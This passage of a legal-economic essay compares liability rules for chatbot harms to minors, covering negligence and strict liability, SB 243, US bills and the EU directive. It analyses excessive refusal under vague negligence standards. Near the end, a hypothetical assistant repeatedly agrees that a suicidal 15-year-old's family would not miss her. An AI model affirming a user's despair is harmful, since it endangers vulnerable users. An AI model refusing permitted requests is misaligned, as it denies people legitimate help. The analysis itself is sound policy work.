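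A chatbot's activity includes how many teenagers use it and for how many hours. Once a developer has met the standard for crisis detection, negligence law gives it no reason to discourage four-hour conversations, unless the court treats conversation length as part of care. The families suing OpenAI are asking courts to do that when they allege that ChatGPT encouraged users to keep talking. According to Shavell, negligence usually ignores activity because courts would struggle to work out the right amount. Courts would have the same difficulty deciding how many hours a teenager should spend with a chatbot.

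Under negligence, courts must also know how much care the company took and how much would have been best, while in the simplest version of strict liability they need to observe only the harm. Negligence therefore gives a company less reason to take precautions that a court can't see. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how attentively its staff read test conversations.

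"Strict liability" in this model is stricter than American product liability law. The company in the model pays for every injury it causes, whereas a plaintiff under American law must also prove that the product was defective. American strict liability for design defects therefore often works more like the model's negligence rule.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot injures ten children a year and each injury causes a $10 million loss. A safeguard costing $40 million a year would prevent five of the injuries. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $50 million of harm a year.

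In the model, under strict liability, a developer without the safeguard pays $100 million a year for injuries. With the safeguard, it pays $40 million for the safeguard and $50 million for the remaining injuries, or $90 million in all. Under negligence, a developer without the safeguard owes $50 million for the five injuries it should have prevented, while one with the safeguard pays only the $40 million it costs. The developer therefore buys the safeguard under either rule, but the remaining $50 million loss falls on the developer under strict liability and on the families under negligence.

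The table shows what happens if only one injured child in four recovers damages, and what a fourfold increase in damages would then do.

| Situation | Strict liability, no safeguard | Strict liability, safeguard | Negligence, no safeguard | Negligence, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers | $100m | $90m | $50m | $40m |
| One in four recovers | $25m | $52.5m | $12.5m | $40m |
| One in four recovers, with fourfold damages | $100m | $90m | $50m | $40m |

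When only one victim in four wins compensation, the safeguard costs $40 million but reduces expected damages by only $12.5 million. A developer that cares only about money would leave it out under either rule. With these figures, it would buy the safeguard only if more than 80 per cent of victims won compensation. A switch from negligence to strict liability would therefore do little to improve safety unless it also helped many more families win.

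Multiplying damages by four restores the incentive because each successful family then recovers $40 million, which makes up for the three that recover nothing. But the court has to know the recovery rate to choose the right multiple. If half the victims actually recovered, fourfold damages would make the developer pay twice the harm. It would then be willing to spend up to $100 million on a safeguard that prevents only $50 million of injuries.

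American law has no general multiplier of this kind. Punitive damages can raise an award, but they usually require conduct worse than carelessness. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court barred juries from using them to punish a company directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. The multiplier is meant to account for harm to those people. The jury in K.G.M.'s social media case doubled her award, which would be enough only if about half of similar victims recovered.

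### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model works best for a product that people pay for. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, imagine a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. If buyers think the harm is only 75 cents, some of them buy a widget that is worth less to them than its true cost of $11. Liability corrects this by raising the price to $11. But if a chatbot is free and stays free, a teenager sees no price that reflects the risk. The developer might limit free use or show more advertisements, but a parent would learn little about the risk from either.

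When a product is free, the developer's revenue can also understate its value, so strict liability may reduce activity too much. Suppose the children's version of the invented chatbot earns $80 million a year before the cost of safety. Under negligence it makes a $40 million profit, but under the model's strict liability it loses $10 million, so the developer closes it. Closing it would be right if the $80 million were its whole value. But if pupils also got $60 million worth of free tutoring, closing it would leave society $50 million worse off.

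Victims are also hard to identify. A parent may never see the conversations, or may not connect a child's depression with a chatbot. Even a parent who does may be unable to prove causation. Everyone may agree that the invented safeguard, which halves every child's risk, would have prevented five of the ten injuries. But if nobody can tell which five, each family can show only an even chance that it would have helped their child. That falls just short of the "more likely than not" standard, so all ten families could lose.

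Courts also make mistakes. If they require too little care, a developer that meets their standard will spend too little on safety, and if they overvalue injuries, it may spend too much. Such errors may affect new products more. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, describe an earlier experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar risks to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that such a bias discourages companies from introducing safer products. Judges might show the same bias against a crisis detector that saves many children but occasionally provokes a crisis.

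Limited assets cause a different problem, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $60 million. Under strict liability it would go bankrupt with or without the safeguard, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to buy it. Under negligence it would still rather spend $40 million than owe $50 million. A company worth $30 million would skip the safeguard under both rules. Unlike OpenAI, many makers of AI toys can't pay for injuries on this scale.

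### Insurance and settlements

Insurance can pay victims whom a small developer could not, but it can also weaken the developer's reason to be careful. If the premium is $20 million whether or not the developer buys the $40 million safeguard, the developer saves money by leaving it out. An insurer can prevent this by inspecting the product, charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them.

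*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that strict liability generally complements this kind of private regulation. One reason may be that insurers have to predict only how many injuries will occur, not which precautions a jury will later call reasonable. The paper also notes that the reach of liability limits what insurers can regulate, since they have little reason to prevent harm that nobody has to pay for. Geistfeld warns, however, that strict liability could make insurance too expensive. That is more likely for AI, because insurers have few past claims to base prices on.

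If insurers exclude AI from their policies, the effect will depend on the company's size. A large developer would pay for injuries itself, so it would still have a strong reason to prevent them. A small toymaker would probably operate uninsured, and an injured child might collect very little. A legislature could require insurance, but that law would shut the toymaker down if no insurer would sell it a policy.

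Settlements can also hide what went wrong. The undisclosed payments in the Character.AI cases may have given the defendants a strong reason to improve, but other developers can't tell how much a similar design would cost them. Families learn less about which designs have hurt children, so fewer may realize they have a claim.

Medical devices provide some evidence for this last effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally publishes reports of injuries involving devices, but between 1999 and 2019 it collected reports on about 100 kinds of device in a separate system that it did not disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. Chatbot companies hold most of the comparable information about their own products.

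### Whether product liability is worth its cost

A rule that improves safety may still cost more than it is worth. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is often true of product liability, including negligence claims, for widely sold products. They reason that customers avoid products with a bad safety record and regulators already set standards for goods such as cars and medicines, so liability adds only a little safety at a high cost. They cite a survey of the American tort system in which victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid. At that rate, defendants would have to pay about $109 million for the families in the invented example to receive the remaining $50 million.

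Most of their evidence comes from three industries. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but fatal accidents did not fall any faster. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. John Graham's study of the car industry found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988.

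Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, answer that this evidence is too thin to justify abolishing products liability. Aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. A plane is useless unless its maker prevents crashes, and biology limits how far a company can redesign a vaccine. More importantly, the studies measured what happened when courts moved from negligence to strict liability, not how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all.

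The two sides also emphasize different findings from Graham's study of five vehicle safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank. Polinsky and Shavell note that he never found liability necessary for an improvement, because publicity or regulation would eventually have produced it. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, the important findings are that liability usually contributed and sometimes seemed to bring improvements sooner. When children use a product every day, delaying a safety improvement by a few years could mean many more injuries.

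Lawsuits can also strengthen the other two forces by uncovering information that makes customers leave or a regulator act, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge. Goldberg and Zipursky add that if liability, markets and regulation duplicated each other, that would be as good a reason to abolish regulation as to abolish liability. They also think that someone wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it to account, whatever the effect on safety. One of their examples is a child who bites on a nail in a tuna sandwich.

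Chatbots meet only part of Polinsky and Shavell's test. They are widely used and heavily publicized, but no federal agency approves them as the FDA approves medicines. Market pressure is also weak when parents can't see how a safeguard performs. The article gives the example of a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. If buyers and regulators don't understand the shield's value, the manufacturer may fit it only because of the prospect of liability. The same may be true of a chatbot safeguard that keeps working in the fortieth hour of a conversation.

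Polinsky and Shavell's argument about compensation is harder to apply to a child's death. Parents rarely insure against losing a child, since money would not meet any need the death creates. From this, Polinsky and Shavell infer that compensation for grief and suffering forces customers to buy insurance they don't want. But if a court counted only the parents' financial loss, L in Hand's formula would be very small, and the developer would have little financial reason to prevent the death. Large damages may therefore be necessary for deterrence even if they are poor insurance.

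The exchange supports keeping at least a negligence rule for chatbots. It offers much less support for going beyond negligence, since the available studies found that doing so added little or no safety. Goldberg and Zipursky concede that one can reasonably doubt the case for making companies pay when they are not at fault, even in an extended sense.

### What liability does to research and new products

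In theory, liability could stop companies from developing new products by raising costs, as they often say it does, but it could also encourage research into safer designs. In a 1993 study, Viscusi and Moore compared what large American manufacturers spent on liability insurance in the 1980s with how much research they did. At the average level, liability costs raised the intensity of product research by about 15 per cent, but very high costs reduced innovation. The data were a snapshot of different companies, so part of the relationship could arise because inventive companies face more claims.

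Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, studied a sudden increase in liability risk for companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of a jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. DuPont and other large suppliers became wary of selling to any implant maker, because implants were a small part of their business but created much of their legal risk.

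The researchers compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the kinds of implant at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. They also fell relative to implant patents by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants is less likely to have caused the decline. The suppliers' own polymer patents did not fall significantly. Congress exempted most such suppliers in 1998, and implant patents began to recover gradually four or five years later.

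This is probably the best evidence for Goldman's concern that developers would stop offering their models to other companies. Like DuPont, a model developer sells a general-purpose input to many industries, and children's toys may bring it little revenue. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. But a patent count doesn't measure safety, and some of the missing implants might have injured people. DuPont also sold a raw material, while a language model produces the sentences a child reads, so its developer has more control over the danger and more scope to reduce it without leaving the market.

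Galasso and Luo's study of medical device lawsuits covered 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. Major groups of suits lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the companies they targeted were about 40 per cent less likely to seek FDA approval for a new product of the same kind. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation were less often associated with deaths and injuries.

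Part of the slowdown may come from legal caution, because a redesign can suggest that the old version was defective. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit, which suggests that such caution matters less for chatbots. Software is cheaper to change than an implant, and a company that leaves a known danger in place may face more lawsuits from new users.

There seems to be no comparable study of AI companies yet. Recent work is theoretical, and much of it is about how to divide liability between companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to the AI supply chain: if several companies can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them encourages it to spend too little on safety. On that view, exempting model developers would leave toymakers responsible for preventing harms that only the developer can prevent, by retraining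 the model.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes what happens when a court also holds the provider of an AI model liable. The extra liability gives companies a direct reason to spend more on safety, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves them less to spend. Either effect can be larger. In one version of the analysis, neither safety spending nor profits change, because the provider charges its customers a higher fee. That result depends on the paper's assumptions, but it suggests that the company that pays damages may not ultimately bear the cost.

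### Unwanted responses

A developer can reduce its legal risk without making children safer, most simply by excluding minors, who may then turn to something worse. Exclusion is more likely under the model's strict liability, where even a careful developer pays for the remaining injuries, as in the example of the children's version that loses $10 million a year. Under negligence, the developer can keep its young users as long as it takes reasonable care. Character Technologies ended open-ended chat for minors while facing claims under both theories, so its decision doesn't show which one mattered more.

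Under negligence, a developer may also make its chatbot refuse too much. Suppose the developer in the example already has the $40 million safeguard, and a stricter filter would cost $20 million a year in lost business and prevent one more $10 million injury. Under strict liability, the developer would not adopt the filter, because it would lose $20 million to save $10 million. Under negligence, suppose there is an even chance that a jury would decide the filter was required and hold the developer liable for all five remaining injuries. Its expected damages without the filter would be $25 million, which is more than the filter costs, so it would adopt the filter.

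Excessive refusal is therefore more likely under negligence if the standard is vague and jurors can't tell which injuries a precaution would have prevented. A clearer standard would reduce the problem. Strict liability can also cause excessive refusal when the users who lose useful answers pay nothing for the service. The developer must pay for the harm its replies cause but bears little of the harm from unnecessary refusals, since, for example, a teenager who gets no answer to a question about sexual health is unlikely to sue.

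Developers are more likely to avoid learning users' ages under negligence and failure-to-warn rules, because both depend on what the developer knew or should have known. A company might decide not to build an age-prediction system so that it can later say it didn't know a user was 14. Under strict liability as modeled, the company pays for a child's injury whether or not it knew the child's age, and knowing might have helped prevent the injury. Courts can limit the problem under negligence by asking what a reasonable developer would have found out.

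The same reasoning applies to internal safety research. *Operational Agency* notes that courts have long let plaintiffs use a company's own safety reports to prove what it knew. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody study how the chatbot affects lonely teenagers. Under the paper's proposal, a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. That duty makes it harder for a company to ignore research it has already done, but may also discourage it from starting more.

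A lack of research protects a company less under strict liability than under negligence, as the split verdict over the Tinchers' gas tubing illustrates. Keeping records is still risky under strict liability, though, because a family seeking punitive damages will want documents showing that the company knew of a risk and disregarded it.

### Which rule scholars favour for AI

Some scholars think AI calls for strict liability. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI undermines the usual assumptions about who acts for whom so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses. Morgan argued in 2023 for focusing on system defects and the allocation of risk instead of the details of each interaction. This would help families who cannot find out which of a developer's many decisions led to a harmful reply.

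*Acting with AI* takes the narrower view that strict or product liability should apply when an AI system works as a bounded tool and a defect in the tool causes the harm. It also accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of the interaction is unavailable. This second reason is weaker in chatbot cases, which often have a full transcript. But the transcript doesn't show how the developer trained the model, which is the evidence a negligence claim usually needs.

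Shavell's work provides arguments both for and against holding chatbot companies strictly liable. Outside product cases, courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting with explosives. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that the activity should not have to be uncommon. On that reasoning, a chatbot company could not escape strict liability just because a billion people use chatbots. But he and Polinsky are sceptical of liability to a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. They are much less sceptical of liability to strangers, such as people whose homes are near a factory that explodes.

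A child who uses a chatbot is neither clearly a customer of the developer nor clearly a stranger to it. The child chose the product, as a customer does, but may have paid nothing and may not recognize the danger. The parents could switch the child to another product, but only if they knew what was happening. The less a family can protect itself by switching products, the more its position resembles a stranger's, and the stronger the economic case for making the developer pay for the harm.

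Supporters of negligence can point out that it requires a developer to take reasonable precautions but not to insure every user. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most prominent AI bills in the United States have relied on liability, particularly negligence. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would keep negligence but help families with the evidence when a chatbot actively encourages suicide. The proposal is meant to raise the share of victims who recover damages, which in the invented example affects the developer's decision more than the choice between the two rules does.

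The *Framework* would protect developers from claims over customers' misuse if a private body under government supervision certified them. That could work if the certifier required the $40 million safeguard and checked that it was effective. If the certifier asked for less, a certified developer would have no legal reason to buy the safeguard, and the families of all ten children would bear their own losses.

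## Statutes that set a different liability rule

A legislature can decide in advance which safeguards a company owes children, who may sue, and for how much. For example, a federal safety standard has covered cigarette lighters since 1994, and researchers have measured its effect. For chatbots, California has a statute in force and Congress is considering several bills. A new European Union directive on product liability, which treats software as a product, applies from December 9, 2026.

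### The lighter standard

The campaign to regulate lighters took place at the same time as the lawsuits over them. In 1985, the year Kenneth Hempstead set fire to his brother's bedding, petitioners asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require child-resistant lighters. The CPSC estimated that from 1986 to 1988, children under five playing with lighters started 5,900 home fires and caused 170 deaths a year. In July 1993, some months after Judge Rosenn revived the Griggs family's negligence claim, the CPSC's three commissioners voted unanimously for a mandatory standard. They expected it to prevent about 100 deaths a year.

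The standard covers disposable and novelty lighters made or imported after July 12, 1994. Manufacturers may choose the mechanism, but at least 85 per cent of the children in a test, all between 42 and 51 months old, must be unable to work the lighter. Each child gets a surrogate lighter, which contains no fuel and gives a sound or visual signal when a real one would have lit. A child who fails to operate it in five minutes sees a demonstration and then has five more minutes to try.

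According to CPSC, a lighter passes if 10 or fewer of the first 100 children manage to operate it and fails if 19 or more do. If 11 to 18 do, a second panel of 100 children tries it, and the lighter fails if 31 or more of the 200 operate it. The mechanism must also reset itself after every use, last as long as the lighter, work safely in normal use and be hard to override.

The original standard did not cover utility lighters, the kind that started the Calles fire in 1998, because nobody had yet identified them as a hazard to playing children, according to *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002). By the time CPSC extended the standard to them in 1999, it had identified 237 fires that children under five had reportedly started with them since 1988, and 45 deaths. The extension covers lighters made or imported after December 22, 2000. The on/off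 switch common on utility lighters did not qualify as child-resistant, because a small child could work it and it did not reset itself.

The effect of the 1994 standard was close to the forecast. Smith and colleagues studied fires that children started with cigarette lighters in 1985–87 and in 1997–99. To separate the standard's effect from any general decline in fires, they compared under-fives with older children, whom the standard was not meant to stop. Under-fives' share of these fires fell from 71 to 48 per cent, or from about 2.4 fires for every one an older child started to about 0.9.

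After adjusting for population, the researchers estimated that the standard had reduced fires started by young children by 58 per cent relative to those started by older children. They calculated that it prevented 3,300 fires, 100 deaths and 660 injuries in 1998. These figures are uncertain because the earlier data covered only 113 fires and the fire departments were not a random sample. But if the mechanisms also stopped some five- and six-year-olds, the method understates the benefit.

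### What an equivalent test for a chatbot would measure

A chatbot test would also need a surrogate, because nobody should put a suicidal teenager in front of an untested model. Adult testers or simulated users could play teenagers in scripted conversations, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did. The equivalent of the demonstration could be for the tester to try a well-known way around any initial refusal, such as claiming to be writing a story.

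Failure is harder to define for a chatbot than for a lighter. A surrogate lighter either gives its signal or doesn't, but clinicians may disagree about whether a sympathetic reply encouraged a user. The test would probably have to count only a few clear failures, such as giving a method of suicide, discouraging the user from telling anyone, or not directing the user to a person who can help. Because a lighter's safeguard must reset itself, the chatbot test could check whether its safeguard still works after hundreds of messages. To reflect the requirement about normal use, it could also count how often the chatbot wrongly refuses an adult.

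The pass mark for lighters would be far too lenient for chatbots. CPSC's chairman, Ann Brown, called child resistance "only a second line of defense" when CPSC announced that the standard had taken effect, since parents were supposed to keep lighters out of reach. A parent can't keep a chatbot out of reach of a child who uses it for homework. But a stricter mark requires a larger test. If a chatbot has no failures in 200 independent conversations, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

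A developer may also change its model every few weeks, so a single test before launch would soon be out of date. The developer could train the model on the test conversations, so the testers would have to keep some secret.

### California's SB 243

No American chatbot statute yet sets such a pass mark. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, mostly requires notices and procedures. It applies to the "operator" of a companion chatbot, meaning whoever makes the platform available to users in the state. It therefore probably does not cover a developer that only supplies the underlying model.

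The operator must maintain a protocol for every user that aims to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish the protocol's details. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it is, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Three further duties apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, and by default remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The last duty may not cover a written role-play that describes a sexual scene without telling the child to do anything, although much of Megan Garcia's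 complaint was about such role-play.

The word "knows" gives a company a reason not to find out a user's age. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, may weaken that incentive. The Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating systems and app stores to send app developers a signal of a user's age group, and treats developers that receive it as knowing the user's age. The signal would be wrong if a child or parent entered a false age.

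It is also unclear whether SB 243 covers general-purpose assistants. The statute applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as those that give human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue. The word "only" helps families who sue over ChatGPT, since many people use it for more than productivity. Its memory and warmth also fit the definition quite well.

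Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations. If an operator failed to send 40 required reminders and a court counted each one separately, the minimum award would be $40,000. After a death, actual damages would normally be much larger than the minimum, but the family would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

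From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret, because a high figure could mean good detection, many distressed users or many false alarms. Pass rates on a test shared by all operators would be more informative.

### Other states and Congress

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. But only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so an injured child can't sue under it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a technology-policy think tank, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026. Ambrose warns that differing state rules would complicate compliance without protecting children well, and prefers parental controls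 and targeted safeguards to age verification and bans.

PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes the states as filling a gap left by Congress. Two Senate bills could fill it in very different ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. The act would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, but courts would still decide which designs are defective.

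The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Blumenthal a month later, would instead require specific safeguards. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Neither bill is law. In June 2026, Senators Curtis and Schiff unveiled a third bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

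The two chambers also disagree about children's online safety more generally. The House passed a package by a large majority in June 2026, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) notes that the Senate has different versions of some of the measures. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals covering addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

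Federal law could also take rights away from families by pre-empting, or overriding, state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to override many of them, though not those protecting children. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

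Whether the Raines and other families could still sue would depend on the exact wording of any such law. A law that overrode only statutes written for AI would remove SB 243 but leave ordinary negligence and product liability in place. A broader law could remove those as well. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices also barred many injured patients' lawsuits, because a duty under tort law is a requirement. If Congress used similar words and gave individuals no federal claim, a family might be unable to sue anyone.

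### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable under national law for defective products, without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither directive, until a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

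Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. Companies keep changing chatbots after launch, however, and an update brings a chatbot under the new rules if it counts as a substantial modification. Unless safety legislation sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Adding a companion mode to a homework assistant might qualify, but a routine correction would not. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) also warns companies that updates may bring older products under the directive.

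The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the articles, include software that people use over the internet as a service, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail in Europe. It also makes no difference whether the user pays.

Information, however, is not a product, and the recitals list the contents of e-books and media files as examples of information. The EU's Court of Justice had already made this distinction in the *Krone* case (2021), in which a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have written minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

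A developer could compare a harmful reply to the newspaper's advice. The family could answer that the software itself produced the reply, whereas the paper and ink did not cause the newspaper's mistake. They could also cite a recital under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for harm that behaviour causes. The family probably has the better argument, but European judges may distinguish design from content much as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*.

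A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but the court asks what the public is entitled to expect rather than what users actually expect, so a chatbot's bad reputation shouldn't lower the standard. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including children's foreseeable behaviour, and the specific needs of the product's intended user group. A chatbot open to 13-year-olds has to meet teenagers' needs on both grounds, while a family suing over an adults-only app would rely mainly on foreseeable use. A developer cannot make a defective product safe just by adding warnings.

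The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, this means medically certified harm that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. Diagnosed depression would qualify, but unhappiness or attachment to a chatbot would not. National law determines whether the victim is also compensated for pain and suffering.

### Evidence and presumptions

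Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so the rules on evidence may matter as much as the definition of a product. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence to the extent necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its data. Judges can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees them.

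The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A family might argue that a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide is also one, though a developer would object that the meaning of a reply is rarely so obvious.

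If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. This may help claimants little at first, because under the recitals judges should rely mainly on similar cases, and there are hardly any about chatbots. Another presumption, which looks more useful, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning, and under them a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

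Developers have defences too. A product is not defective merely because a better version appears later, so OpenAI's launch of a teen mode would not by itself make earlier versions defective. A company is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. For a chatbot, that includes knowledge that becomes available while the company can still update it, so a developer that learns of a danger after launch can't rely on its earlier ignorance.

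### How far member states have got

The deadline for national laws is December 9, 2026, and many countries will miss it. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of October 9, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on December 4.

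Families could lose their claims because of the delay. Under EU law, a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. National judges must read existing law in line with the directive where they can, and a person harmed by a government's failure to act may be able to sue the state, but both routes are uncertain.

National laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to make them uniform. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Dutch draft does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised. Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use milder wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make that presumption easier to obtain.

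The directive does not help people who sue for carelessness. A separate AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Lawmakers are divided over reviving AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

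### One teenager under four rules

Suppose that in 2027 a 15-year-old uses a newly released general-purpose assistant open to users aged 13 and over. She entered a birth date that made her appear to be 19, but she often mentions tenth grade. For four months she writes to it about suicide. Each time it gives her a hotline number and then continues the conversation, and several times it agrees that her family would not miss her. She attempts suicide and survives, with physical injuries and diagnosed depression. Her mother had noticed the late nights but never asked about them. The table compares her claims in California with a claim in Germany under the directive.

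| | Negligence | Strict liability | SB 243 | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the assistant be a product? | No | Yes, and OpenAI disputes this for ChatGPT | No, but it must be a companion chatbot | Yes, and software is one |
| Her main task | Prove carelessness | Prove that the design caused the harm | Prove a violation | Prove a defect, perhaps with a presumption |
| Effect of her false age | Weakens her case, though the school references help | Matters less | Probably removes the duties owed to known minors | Matters less, because children foreseeably lie about age |
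| Her mother's inattention | May reduce damages for pain and suffering | Same | Unclear | Does not reduce the developer's liability to her |
| Money | Full damages, possibly punitive | Same | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees | Full material loss, and pain and suffering under German law |

She is most likely to lose under SB 243. The assistant gave her the hotline number, and the company can say it did not know she was a minor. She could argue that a protocol doesn't prevent suicidal content if it lets the chatbot agree with her despair, but the statute doesn't say how well a protocol must work. Negligence suits her facts better because a jury can ask why months of similar messages never led to more than a phone number.

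The directive helps her mainly by treating the assistant as a product rather than a service and by not counting her mother's conduct against her, though her own conduct may still reduce the award. Strict liability in California could be as favourable if the judge accepted that the assistant was a product, because the developer would have to justify the assistant's design once she had proved that the design caused her harm. An American jury might also award far more than a German court.

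Small changes in the facts would reverse some of these results. If she had given her real age and the assistant had never sent a break reminder or a hotline number, she could easily prove violations of SB 243. If she had suffered only dependence and lost sleep, with no diagnosis, she would recover nothing under the directive, and a negligence claim would be difficult. She might still recover $1,000 per violation under SB 243, so the statute may be most useful for injuries too small to support an ordinary lawsuit.

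### Whether compliance should protect a developer

American law usually treats a company's compliance with a safety statute as evidence in its favor, not as a complete defense. Under section 4 of the Third Restatement, a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce, but a product that complies can still be defective. Likewise, under the Consumer Product Safety Act, following a federal safety rule does not relieve a company of liability under state law, so a family can still sue over a lighter that passed the panel test.

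SB 243 likewise leaves all other legal duties in place. Texas law is more favorable to companies. Texas courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk that caused the injury. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator. No such federal standard exists for chatbots, and complying with a California statute would not trigger the presumption.

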